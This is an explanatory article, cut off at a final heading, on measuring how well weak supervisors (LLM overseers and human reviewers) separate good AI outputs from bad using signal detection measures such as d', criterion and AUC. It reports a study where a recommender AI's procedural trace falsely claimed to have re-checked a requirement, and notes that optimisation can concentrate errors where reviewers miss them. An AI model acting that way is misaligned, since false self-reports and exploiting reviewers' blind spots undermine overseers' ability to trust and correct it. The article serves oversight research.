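# How well weak supervisors tell good AI outputs from bad: measurement with signal detection methods, and what it implies for oversight

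## What it means for a supervisor to tell good work from bad

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes this definition from a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, and adds that nobody has documented a frontier AI company using the field's protocols in production. A supervisor here is a person or model that accepts, rejects, scores or compares another system's outputs; papers also use the terms "judge", "verifier" and "overseer". A weak supervisor is less capable than the system that produced the outputs, while a strong one is at least as capable or has the correct answers.

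Developers often use a supervisor's verdicts as the reward in training, so a wrong verdict can teach the model the wrong thing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) notes that stronger models may write plans, proofs or code that people and weaker models cannot fully verify. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), on AI systems doing safety research, warns that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

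Giving the supervisor more time or more material does not necessarily help. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (2026), people judged an AI system's answers and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A supervisor whose confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike has become more lenient, without necessarily getting better at telling them apart. Resolution here means how well a supervisor's judgments separate good outputs from bad ones, regardless of how strict the supervisor is overall.

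### Four outcomes

Suppose every output is either good or bad, and we have an answer key of trusted labels. Each of the supervisor's verdicts then falls into one of four cells.

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is good** | True acceptance | False rejection |
| **Output is bad** | False acceptance | True rejection |

Psychologists call the cells in the top row hits and misses, and those in the bottom row false alarms and correct rejections. Each row adds up to 100%, so one number from each row is enough to fill in the table. The true acceptance rate is the share of good outputs that the supervisor accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Machine learning papers usually call these TPR and FPR, though papers about catching errors often count a rejection as the "positive", which swaps the rows and columns.

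A test of a supervisor needs both good and bad outputs. John Wixted's article on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to every one. The participant may have an excellent memory, or may be an amnesic who says "yes" to everything. Similarly, a supervisor that accepts every output will get a perfect score on a test set with no bad outputs.

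Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, has a related weakness. It depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are good before any supervision. If 90% of a model's outputs are good, a supervisor that accepts all of them without reading them is 90% accurate.

### Two curves and a movable line

Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy combines: how well someone can tell two cases apart, and how readily they say yes. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a foggy night, when you hear what might be footsteps, see what might be an outline, and have to decide whether anyone is there. The theory assumes that you combine this evidence into a single number. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies, so it is sometimes higher for an empty street than for an occupied one.

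Signal detection theory grew out of radar and psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that sensations carry random error, which is why the lighter of two similar weights sometimes feels heavier. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed the modern mathematics in the 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage should decide whether its source is noise or signal plus noise. A radar operator looking at a blip faces much the same problem. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the approach to people looking for faint lights against a lit background. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, Swets had borrowed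 the idea from Second World War radar experts. He later helped bring it into medical diagnosis.

Signal detection theory treats a supervisor's impression of how good an output is as a number. These numbers form one bell curve for good outputs and another, centered lower, for bad outputs. The curves overlap because some bad work looks convincing and some good work looks doubtful. The supervisor accepts every output whose number is above a threshold, called the criterion. If it lowers the criterion, it accepts more good outputs but also more bad ones. It can accept more good outputs and fewer bad ones only if the curves overlap less.

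Two quantities describe this picture. The first, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the line relative to the point midway between the means. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas, here in terms of acceptance:

d' = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

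c = −½ [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z takes a share and returns the point that has that share of the area under a bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99, z(0.16) is about −0.99 and z(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formulas for d' and c follow from placing the line at zero. If a supervisor accepts 84% of good outputs, 84% of the good curve lies to the right of the line, so that curve's mean is z(0.84), or 0.99. If it accepts 16% of bad outputs, the bad curve's mean is z(0.16), or −0.99. Subtracting the bad mean from the good mean gives d'. Averaging the two means gives the midpoint, and c is the line's position minus the midpoint. Since the line is at zero, the formula for c is the average with a minus sign.

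A d' of 0 means that the supervisor cannot tell good from bad at all. A negative c means the supervisor is lenient, and a positive c means the supervisor is strict. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas and sign convention to study when language models choose to act. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c. Counting rejection as the positive response also reverses the sign of c but does not change d'.

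### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Take two supervisors, A and B, who judge the same set of outputs, half of them good.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 84% | 99% |
| False acceptance rate | 16% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| d' | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| c | 0 | −0.92 |

A and B are equally accurate. B's higher d' shows that it is considerably better at telling good outputs from bad, but it loses that advantage by being too lenient, with its line almost a full standard deviation to the left of the midpoint. If B moved its line to the midpoint, it would accept about 92% of good outputs and 8% of bad ones, and its accuracy would rise to 92% without B getting any better at telling them apart. A's line is already in the best place for a set in which half the outputs are good and both kinds of error are equally bad, so A can become more accurate only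 by getting better at telling good outputs from bad.

In practice, people have mistaken a change in the criterion for a loss of sensitivity, which calls for different remedies. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion. They also write that radiologists in the 1940s were puzzled to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. The classifications differed partly because some radiologists were stricter than others. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images leniently and then re-examine the positive ones strictly.

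The best place for the line depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. Landy derives the rule for an ideal observer. If both errors are equally bad, the best c, measured from the midpoint, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of bad outputs to good ones, divided by d'. When half the outputs are good, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the line belongs at the midpoint. If only one output in ten is good, A should move its line to about 1.1, where it accepts 46% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones. B should move its line to about 0.78, where it accepts 74% of good outputs and just over 1% of bad ones. A supervisor with less resolution has to reject much more good work to keep bad work out. Landy notes that human observers typically shift their line in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but not far enough.

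The base rate also affects how likely an accepted output is to be good. In the set where half the outputs are good, 84% of the outputs that A accepts are good, compared with 76% for B at its original setting. If only one output in ten is good, and each supervisor's d' and c stay the same, those figures fall to 37% and 26%.

### Sliding the line: the ROC curve

A supervisor's true and false acceptance rates describe it at one level of strictness. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate at every level, from the corner where the supervisor accepts nothing to the corner where it accepts everything. With no resolution, the supervisor accepts equal shares of the good and bad outputs at every level, so the curve is a straight diagonal between the corners. More resolution bends the curve towards the top left.

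The ROC curve makes it possible to compare A and B at equal leniency. These are points on their curves, worked out from their d' values:

| False acceptance rate | A accepts this share of good outputs | B accepts this share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 88% |
| 16% | 84% | 97% |
| 31% | 93% | 99% |

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes all these comparisons in one number. It runs from 0.5 for the diagonal to 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen good output makes a stronger impression than a randomly chosen bad one. In an exercise from Third Bit's programming lesson *Signal Detection Theory Analysis*, two noise items score 0.1 and 0.4, and two signal items score 0.35 and 0.8. The signal item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

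The area under the curve equals the chance that a random good output ranks above a random bad one. If the line is placed at any one good output, the share of bad outputs below the line is the share that this output ranks above. Averaging that share over all the good outputs gives the chance for a random pair, and the same averaging adds up the area under the curve slice by slice. When the bell curves are equally wide, AUC is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of d' divided by the square root of 2. This gives an AUC of 0.92 for A and 0.98 for B.

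A supervisor's confidence ratings can supply these points without anyone asking it to change its strictness. Each boundary between adjacent ratings can serve as the line between good and bad, so a five-point scale yields four points on the curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the procedure for language models.

The extra points matter because comparing A with B assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which a single pair of rates cannot test. If impressions of bad outputs varied about 2.7 times as much as impressions of good ones, the same supervisor could produce A's rates on a strict day and B's on a lenient day, and the apparent difference in resolution would not be real.

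### A case with AI overseers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied these measures to five language models acting as overseers. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The overseers could always see the review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied how elaborately the recommender described its own checking. They thought a polished description might make the overseers more likely to approve bad work, or might make them more cautious by giving them more claims to check.

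As a group, the overseers became more suspicious. Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive, but the rates here are for acceptance. When the reviews had no label saying which restaurant they described, the most elaborate account cut the true acceptance rate from 61% to 40% and false acceptances from about 1% to none. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which alone would suggest worse supervisors, but d' rose from 2.4 to 2.7 and c rose from 0.94 to 1.58.

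Strictness clearly rose, but it is less clear that d' stayed steady. A false acceptance rate of exactly zero makes d' infinite, so the researchers had to apply a standard correction that in effect adds half an error. The corrected d' therefore depends partly on the number of judgments, which was about 285 for bad outputs in each condition. On tasks this easy, a small loss of resolution could have gone unnoticed.

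### Measuring resolution, and doing without it

All of these calculations require an answer key, which is often unavailable when the supervisor is weak. To measure resolution without one, researchers can check whether raters agree with one another, or fit a statistical model that estimates each output's quality and how steeply a rater's judgments rise with that quality. Item response theory calls this slope discrimination.

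A better-placed line would fix B's problem, but it would not help a supervisor whose d' is close to zero, because that supervisor lacks resolution. Researchers who study weak-to-strong training ask whether such a supervisor's labels could still teach a stronger model something useful.

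## The detection view: measure sensitivity apart from strictness

A developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether to replace a supervisor or just change how strict it is. If sensitivity (d') is low, the developer needs a more capable supervisor or better evidence, but new instructions or a different cutoff on the supervisor's scores may be enough to fix one that is too strict or too lenient.

Accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to accuracy in real work if the share of good outputs differs. Supervisors A and B are both 84% accurate when half the outputs are good. If 90% are good and neither supervisor changes, A stays at 84% and B rises to 96%. If only 10% are good, B falls to 72%. Their d' values (1.99 and 2.82) stay the same. A developer who knows how often a supervisor accepts good outputs and how often it accepts bad ones can calculate its accuracy for any mix, and can use d'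 to calculate the accuracy it could reach with a better-placed acceptance line.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift in strictness that did not show up in accuracy. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, three groups got recommendations from a simulated AI assistant that was right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, while the group with only the tools showed no significant shift. The groups did not differ significantly in d' either, though each person judged only ten cases in the test phase, so the study could have missed a modest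 change.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A weak and a strong supervisor have to judge the same outputs for their d' values to be comparable, because d' depends on the outputs as well as on the supervisor. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar problem with human labelers who decide whether social media posts break a bullying policy. Most posts are obviously harmless ("Happy birthday!"), so the labelers' error rates depend heavily on how many of these they see. Easy cases also affect d'. Suppose a researcher doubles the number of bad outputs in A's test by adding absurd ones, all of which A rejects. A's false acceptance rate falls from 16% to 8%, and its d' rises from 1.99 to 2.40.

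The answer key has to come from something more reliable than either supervisor, such as a formal proof check or errors that the researcher planted. If the strong supervisor writes the key, that supervisor gets a perfect score however accurate it is. Mistakes in the key also make supervisors look more alike. If 5% of the labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, A's measured d' falls to 1.73 and B's to 2.11, so the gap shrinks by more than half.

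Each supervisor should rate its confidence that an output is good, for example from 1 to 5, instead of only accepting or rejecting. The researcher can then draw an ROC curve for each of two supervisors and check whether one curve lies above the other everywhere. If the curves cross, the choice of supervisor depends on how strict the developer wants the supervisor to be.

The ratings can also be used to check the theory. Landy explains that if both bell curves are equally wide, plotting the z of each rate turns the ROC curve into a straight line with a slope of 1. Another check is to move the supervisor's line on purpose. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts came from a person or an AI. The researchers tried to shift the models' line by swapping the order of the two answers, and by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If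 signal detection theory describes the models well, these changes should not change d'.

The usual correction for rates of 0% or 100%, which Hautus proposed in 1995, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, and so 1 to each row's total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends this for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It also recommends estimating d' across several test items, since a single item contains few errors. Landy reports that Hautus advised correcting every table, not only those with a rate of 0% or 100%. The correction changes d' in other tables too. If B accepts 99 of 100 good outputs and 31 of 100 bad ones, its corrected rates are 99.5/101 and 31.5/101, and its d' drops from 2.82 to 2.66.

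### How precise a measured d' is

Suppose A judges 100 good outputs and accepts 84 of them. The standard error of that share is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or 0.037. Dividing by the height of the standard bell curve at that point, 0.243, converts it into a standard error for z, which is 0.151. With 100 bad outputs, the false acceptance rate contributes the same amount. The general formula combines the two:

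SE(d') = √[ p(1 − p) / (n₁h₁²) + q(1 − q) / (n₂h₂²) ]

Here p and q are the true and false acceptance rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of good and bad outputs, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the bell curve at z(p) and z(q). The standard error for A is 0.21, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is 1.99 ± 0.42.

B's interval is wider, at 2.82 ± 0.78, because the estimate depends on a single rejected good output. If A and B judged separate sets of this size, the difference in d' would be 0.83 ± 0.88, so 100 outputs of each kind would not quite establish that B is better. Four times as many outputs would halve the margin of error. The margin is usually narrower too if both supervisors judge the same outputs, because they tend to find the same ones difficult. A researcher can estimate the margin in that case by resampling the outputs many times and recalculating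 both d' values each time.

Repeated judgments of one output do not count as separate evidence in these formulas. Chen and colleagues asked each model about the same recommendation three times, so they used the task rather than the single judgment as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

### Converting between formats

Some supervisors accept or reject outputs one at a time, while others see two outputs and pick the better one. Percentages from the two formats are not comparable, because a pair gives the supervisor two impressions to work with. If the impressions are independent, the difference between them has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The supervisor picks the good output whenever the difference is above zero, which gives the same value as the AUC:

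pairwise accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z: it gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. Multiplying the z of pairwise accuracy by √2 therefore gives d'. For example, a supervisor with a d' of 1.05 judges 77% of pairs correctly. In a balanced set of single outputs, it gets 70% right if its line is in the best place. Someone who compared the two percentages would wrongly conclude that they came from supervisors of different ability.

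The two outputs usually answer the same question, and a hard question can make both look doubtful. Shared effects like this cancel out when the outputs are compared, which makes the comparison easier. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the divisor √2 becomes 1, and A picks the good output 98% of the time instead of 92%. Landy notes that people often favor one of the two positions, so researchers should present each pair in both orders.

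Efficiency is the squared ratio of two d' values. Vision researchers use it to compare people with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the available information. For A and B it is (1.99/2.82)², or about 0.50. Squaring makes the ratio easier to interpret because d' squared grows in proportion to the number of independent impressions averaged. Averaging reduces the spread but leaves the distance between the means unchanged. An efficiency of 0.50 therefore means that the average of two independent impressions from A gives the same d' as one impression from B. Two copies of the same model probably share many of their mistakes. If so, matching B would take more than two copies of A, and at some point adding copies would stop helping.

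### Overseers that became stricter

The restaurant study by Chen and colleagues is a good test of this approach because the overseers' accuracy fell while their ability to catch errors did not. The five overseers were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B, and each did 19 tasks. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The bad recommendation was a restaurant where a reviewer complained about an $80 meal for two.

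The recommender's account of its own checking, which Chen and colleagues call a "procedural trace", came in four levels: no account, a four-step summary, a seven-step account that went through the requirements one by one, and that longer account with an added claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. In the bad recommendations, the restaurant failed to meet that requirement, so the claim was false. The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt named the restaurant it described. They ran every combination three times and obtained 4,551 usable judgments.

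Despite the false claims, the overseers rejected more than 99% of bad recommendations at every level, and in 98% of these rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But three of the overseers also rejected many more good recommendations with the most elaborate account than with no account. The table gives the share of good recommendations that each of them rejected in both cases.

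| Overseer | Excerpts without restaurant names | Excerpts with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The two Claude models' rates rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without names. Across all five overseers, each step up in elaborateness multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44. Length does not seem to fully explain this, since Qwen rejected slightly more good recommendations with the seven-step account (98%) than with the longer one.

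When the excerpts didn't name the restaurants, the overseer cited difficulty telling which one a review described in about 60% of its false rejections. Adding the names eliminated that complaint. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer objected that no review confirmed a particular requirement.

Because of this strictness, when the excerpts have no names, the seven-step account would prevent about 7 false acceptances but cause about 105 additional false rejections among 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection.

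Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers became more suspicious but no less able to tell good recommendations from bad. The group figures fit that conclusion, but the data are inconclusive for Qwen, the most affected overseer. Its published rates and c values imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. With the most elaborate account and no names, Qwen accepted about 2 of 57 good recommendations and none of 57 bad ones, a result that a supervisor unable to tell them apart could easily produce by chance. But the fall in d' could also be an artifact. Because Qwen already rejected every bad recommendation, the correction for perfect rates caps that half of the formula, and each additional rejection of a good recommendation lowers the estimate. The overseers' stated reasons suggest that they could still see the faults, but the verdicts alone do not establish this.

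The group figures have a different weakness. Combining supervisors who differ in strictness makes d' look lower than it is. For example, suppose two supervisors both have a d' of 2, but one is very lenient (c = −1) and the other very strict (c = 1). Together they accept 74% of good outputs and 26% of bad ones, which gives a d' of only 1.28. Calculating d' for each supervisor and then averaging is better.

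Perfect scores are a problem in other studies too, because the corrected d' then depends only on the size of the test. A supervisor that makes no errors gets 3.96 on 20 good and 20 bad outputs, 5.16 on 100 of each, and 6.58 on 1,000 of each. Two supervisors with perfect scores might differ greatly on harder work. After models scored as high as 97.5% on its multiple-choice test, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* recommended making such tests hard enough that models score between 70% and 85%.

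### Curves of different widths

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested the theory on three small language models: Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with instruction training and one without. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The study treated the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer as the model's impression of how good that answer was, so each model was in effect supervising itself.

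The study predicted that temperature would act like a change in strictness, shifting c and leaving AUC alone. Temperature did shift c, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, well beyond the margin of 0.016 set in advance for "no change". The models also gave fewer correct answers as temperature rose. The version of Llama without instruction training fell from 59% correct on trivia at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so the models judged different outputs at each setting, and the rise in AUC does not show that they became better supervisors.

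The results also contradicted the assumption of equal widths. In all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, impressions of correct answers varied more than impressions of wrong ones. The ROC curves had slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 on z axes, where equal widths would give 1. Human memory experiments typically give a slope of around 0.8. The study suggests that a model has learned some correct answers very well and others only barely, while its wrong answers cluster in between.

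With unequal widths, d' changes when the supervisor moves its line, which is just what it is supposed not to do. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the AUC is 0.84. If the supervisor is strict enough to accept only 5% of bad outputs, its d' is 1.81. If it accepts half of them, its d' is 1.15. A related measure called d_a avoids this by allowing for the slope, s:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(true acceptance rate) − s × z(false acceptance rate)]

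The slope s equals the standard deviation of impressions of bad outputs divided by that of good ones. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. In the example, d_a is 1.4 wherever the line is. The formula printed in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* attaches s to the other rate, so its result would change with the line. Estimating s takes at least two points on the ROC curve, which is another reason to collect confidence ratings.

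Unequal widths also mean that an output that makes a better impression is not always more likely to be good. If impressions of bad outputs vary more, their curve is higher at both ends, so in a balanced set the most impressive outputs are more likely to be bad than good. Landy notes that an ideal observer would then use two lines instead of one. This matters to anyone who keeps only the highest-scoring of many outputs.

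d_a still assumes that the curves are bell-shaped, and they might not be. On the trivia questions at a temperature of 1, Mistral had the highest d_a of the three models (1.97, against 1.45 and 1.39 for the two Llamas), and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* describes it as a more capable discriminator than the instruction-trained Llama. But Mistral had the lowest AUC (0.71, against 0.84 and 0.77), and AUC does not assume any particular shape. If the bell-curve model fitted, a d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of 0.92. Part of the discrepancy comes from how the study grouped the log-probabilities, since another grouping lowered Mistral's d_a to about 1.5. AUC still seems the safer basis for ranking these models, and it reverses the conclusion about Mistral.

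### Human reviewers

In their conceptual paper *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for studying human overseers in these terms. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. They separate a person's sensitivity to errors from the tendency to report them, and give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect each. They apply this to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness to judge the outputs against. Researchers who test human reviewers often publish catch rates or AUC, which can sometimes be converted into d'.

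In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to review an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. The reviewers first scored the videos themselves, then rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. The researchers had replaced some of those scores with errors of at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers' ratings separated 26 planted errors from 80 correct scores with an AUC of 0.77, which converts to a d' of about 1.0. If a low agreement rating counts as a rejection, the reviewers rejected 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d' of 1.1 and a c of −0.7.

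Although the reviewers caught only 44% of the errors, they were slightly too strict if wrongly accepting a score is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. About three quarters of the scores were correct, so the best c for a supervisor with this d' would be about −1.0. The reviewers were limited by their sensitivity, which was higher for larger errors. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so d' rose from about 0.7 to 1.1 to 1.4. These figures combine 12 people who probably differed in strictness, so a typical reviewer's own d' may have been somewhat higher. The answer key is also open to question, because one researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments, but alternative keys based on the reviewers' own unaided scores gave almost the same AUC.

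Dratsch and colleagues compared weaker and stronger reviewers in an experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | d' is at least about |
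|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A radiologist who gives the right rating despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected it, so inexperienced radiologists accepted at most 80.2% of wrong suggestions, and they accepted 79.7% of right ones. The d' values are minimums because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then given a different wrong rating. The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have missed nearly all of the difference between them.

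d' can even be negative. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants averaged a d' of about −0.5 when telling AI-generated faces from real ones, while people with exceptional face recognition averaged 0.02. The ordinary participants were more likely to call a face artificial when it was real than when it was AI-generated. With a d' of −0.5, they would pick the real face from a pair only about 36% of the time. A supervisor with a negative d' responds to a real difference between the two kinds of output, but in the wrong direction.

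Some tests of reviewers cannot give a d' because they have no false rejection rate. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) had students search an AI-written report for 12 planted errors. Students could mark any passage, so there was no fixed number of good items from which to calculate that rate. The study does show that reviewers' own feelings are a poor substitute for measurement, because students' satisfaction was almost unrelated to how many errors they detected (r = 0.015).

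### More than one kind of error

A single d' also treats all bad outputs as if they came from one bell curve. Suppose half of the bad outputs contain arithmetic slips and half rest on a subtle false assumption. A supervisor accepts 84% of good outputs, 2% of those with slips and 50% of those with false assumptions. Its overall d' is 1.64, but its d' is 3.05 for slips and only 0.99 for false assumptions. If a stronger generator stopped making slips, the supervisor's overall d' would fall to 0.99 even though the supervisor had not changed.

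Human reviewers respond differently to different errors. In Dong and colleagues' study, reviewers caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), education experts corrected inaccurate marks on student work, believing in some cases that a person had given the mark and in others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought the original came from an AI rather than a person. When the mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

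The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate d' for each kind of error, using the same good outputs for all of them. Landy describes this design for vision experiments, where signals of several strengths share one set of trials without a signal. It works only if the researcher can sort the errors in advance. Bakalar and colleagues note that the two-curve model also fails when some cases are obviously acceptable, some obviously unacceptable and others ambiguous. They still chose it over more flexible models because it was easier to apply to many labeling tasks.

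They also warn that a low d' can have more than one cause. The task may be hard, or the labelers may be rushing because they do not care about mistakes. It helps to have a strong supervisor judge the same outputs. If its d' is also low, the task is probably hard, and if its d' is high, the outputs contain evidence that the weak supervisor did not use.

All of these methods need an answer key, which some oversight duties lack. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider testing this by having overseers monitor a system and recording whether they detect its errors. They expect such tests to be expensive and hard to transfer between settings. They also note that fairness has several definitions that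 cannot all be satisfied at once, so two examiners could disagree about which outputs the overseer should have rejected.

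## The agreement view: judge supervisors by their consistency with one another

A developer without an answer key can still check whether two supervisors agree on the same outputs. The argument for this is that judgments must be consistent to be accurate. If two supervisors give opposite verdicts on an output, or one supervisor accepts it on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday, one of the verdicts is wrong.

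Teams that label text data have long relied on this argument. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the usual procedure. The team writes guidelines, has two or more people label a sample, measures their agreement and revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough. One person then labels each remaining item. Passonneau and Carpenter think this is a mistake, because high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

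### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. Two supervisors that each accept 95% of outputs at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two supervisors would agree if each accepted outputs at random at its own overall acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

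For scores, such as marks from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance among ratings of the same output)

If the outputs' average scores have a variance of 3, and ratings of any one output have a variance of 1 around its average, the ICC is 0.75. One version of the ICC treats a difference in strictness as disagreement. Another ignores it, so two supervisors can have an ICC of 1 even if one always scores outputs two points lower than the other.

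### Why unreliable ratings cannot track quality

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error weakens correlations, an effect known as attenuation. His result implies that the correlation between a supervisor's ratings and true quality is at most the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability, which the ICC estimates, is the share of the variance in ratings that would recur if similar raters judged the same outputs again.

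The limit follows from splitting each rating into a part that would recur if the output were rated again and a part that is noise. Only the recurring part can track quality, because noise is unrelated to it. If the recurring part accounts for 49% of the variance in ratings, its correlation with the whole rating is √0.49, or 0.7. The rating's correlation with quality is 0.7 times the recurring part's. No correlation can exceed 1, so the rating's correlation with quality is at most 0.7.

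A developer can therefore use the ICC to set an upper limit on how well ratings track quality, even without an answer key. If the ICC is 0.25, a single rating cannot correlate with quality at more than 0.5, although averaging several raters can raise this limit. A high ICC is much less informative, because the raters might be agreeing about quality, but they might equally be agreeing about length or tone.

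### What agreement implies about d'

Suppose two supervisors both have A's rates, accepting 84% of good outputs and 16% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether an output is good, one supervisor's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. On a good output, both accept with probability 0.84² and both reject with probability 0.16², so they agree 73% of the time. They agree equally often on bad outputs.

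When half the outputs are good, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.46. When 95% are good, the supervisors still agree 73% of the time, but each now accepts 81% of outputs. This raises chance agreement to 69%, and kappa falls to 0.14. The general formula for two such supervisors is:

kappa = (t − f)² × g(1 − g) / [a(1 − a)]

Here t and f are the true and false acceptance rates, g is the base rate and a is the share of all outputs that each supervisor accepts. The table applies the formula to a pair of supervisors like A and a pair like B, who is more discerning but lenient.

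| Share of outputs that are good | Kappa for two like A (d' = 1.99) | Kappa for two like B (d' = 2.82) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.52 |

If only 10% of outputs are good, the pair with the lower d' has the higher kappa, because B is far too lenient for a set with so few good outputs. Kappa also falls when two supervisors differ in strictness. Two independent supervisors with a d' of 2 have a kappa of 0.47 on a balanced set if both put their line at the midpoint (c = 0). If one is very lenient (c = −1) and the other very strict (c = 1), kappa drops to 0.19.

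We can also use the formula to work back from kappa to d'. Suppose two equally accurate supervisors each accept 80.6% of outputs, their kappa is 0.14, and we know that 95% of the outputs are good. Solving for t − f gives 0.68. Combining this with the acceptance rate gives t = 84% and f = 16%, so d' is 1.99. So agreement measures resolution only if we know the base rate and the supervisors' errors are independent.

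### Agreement without resolution

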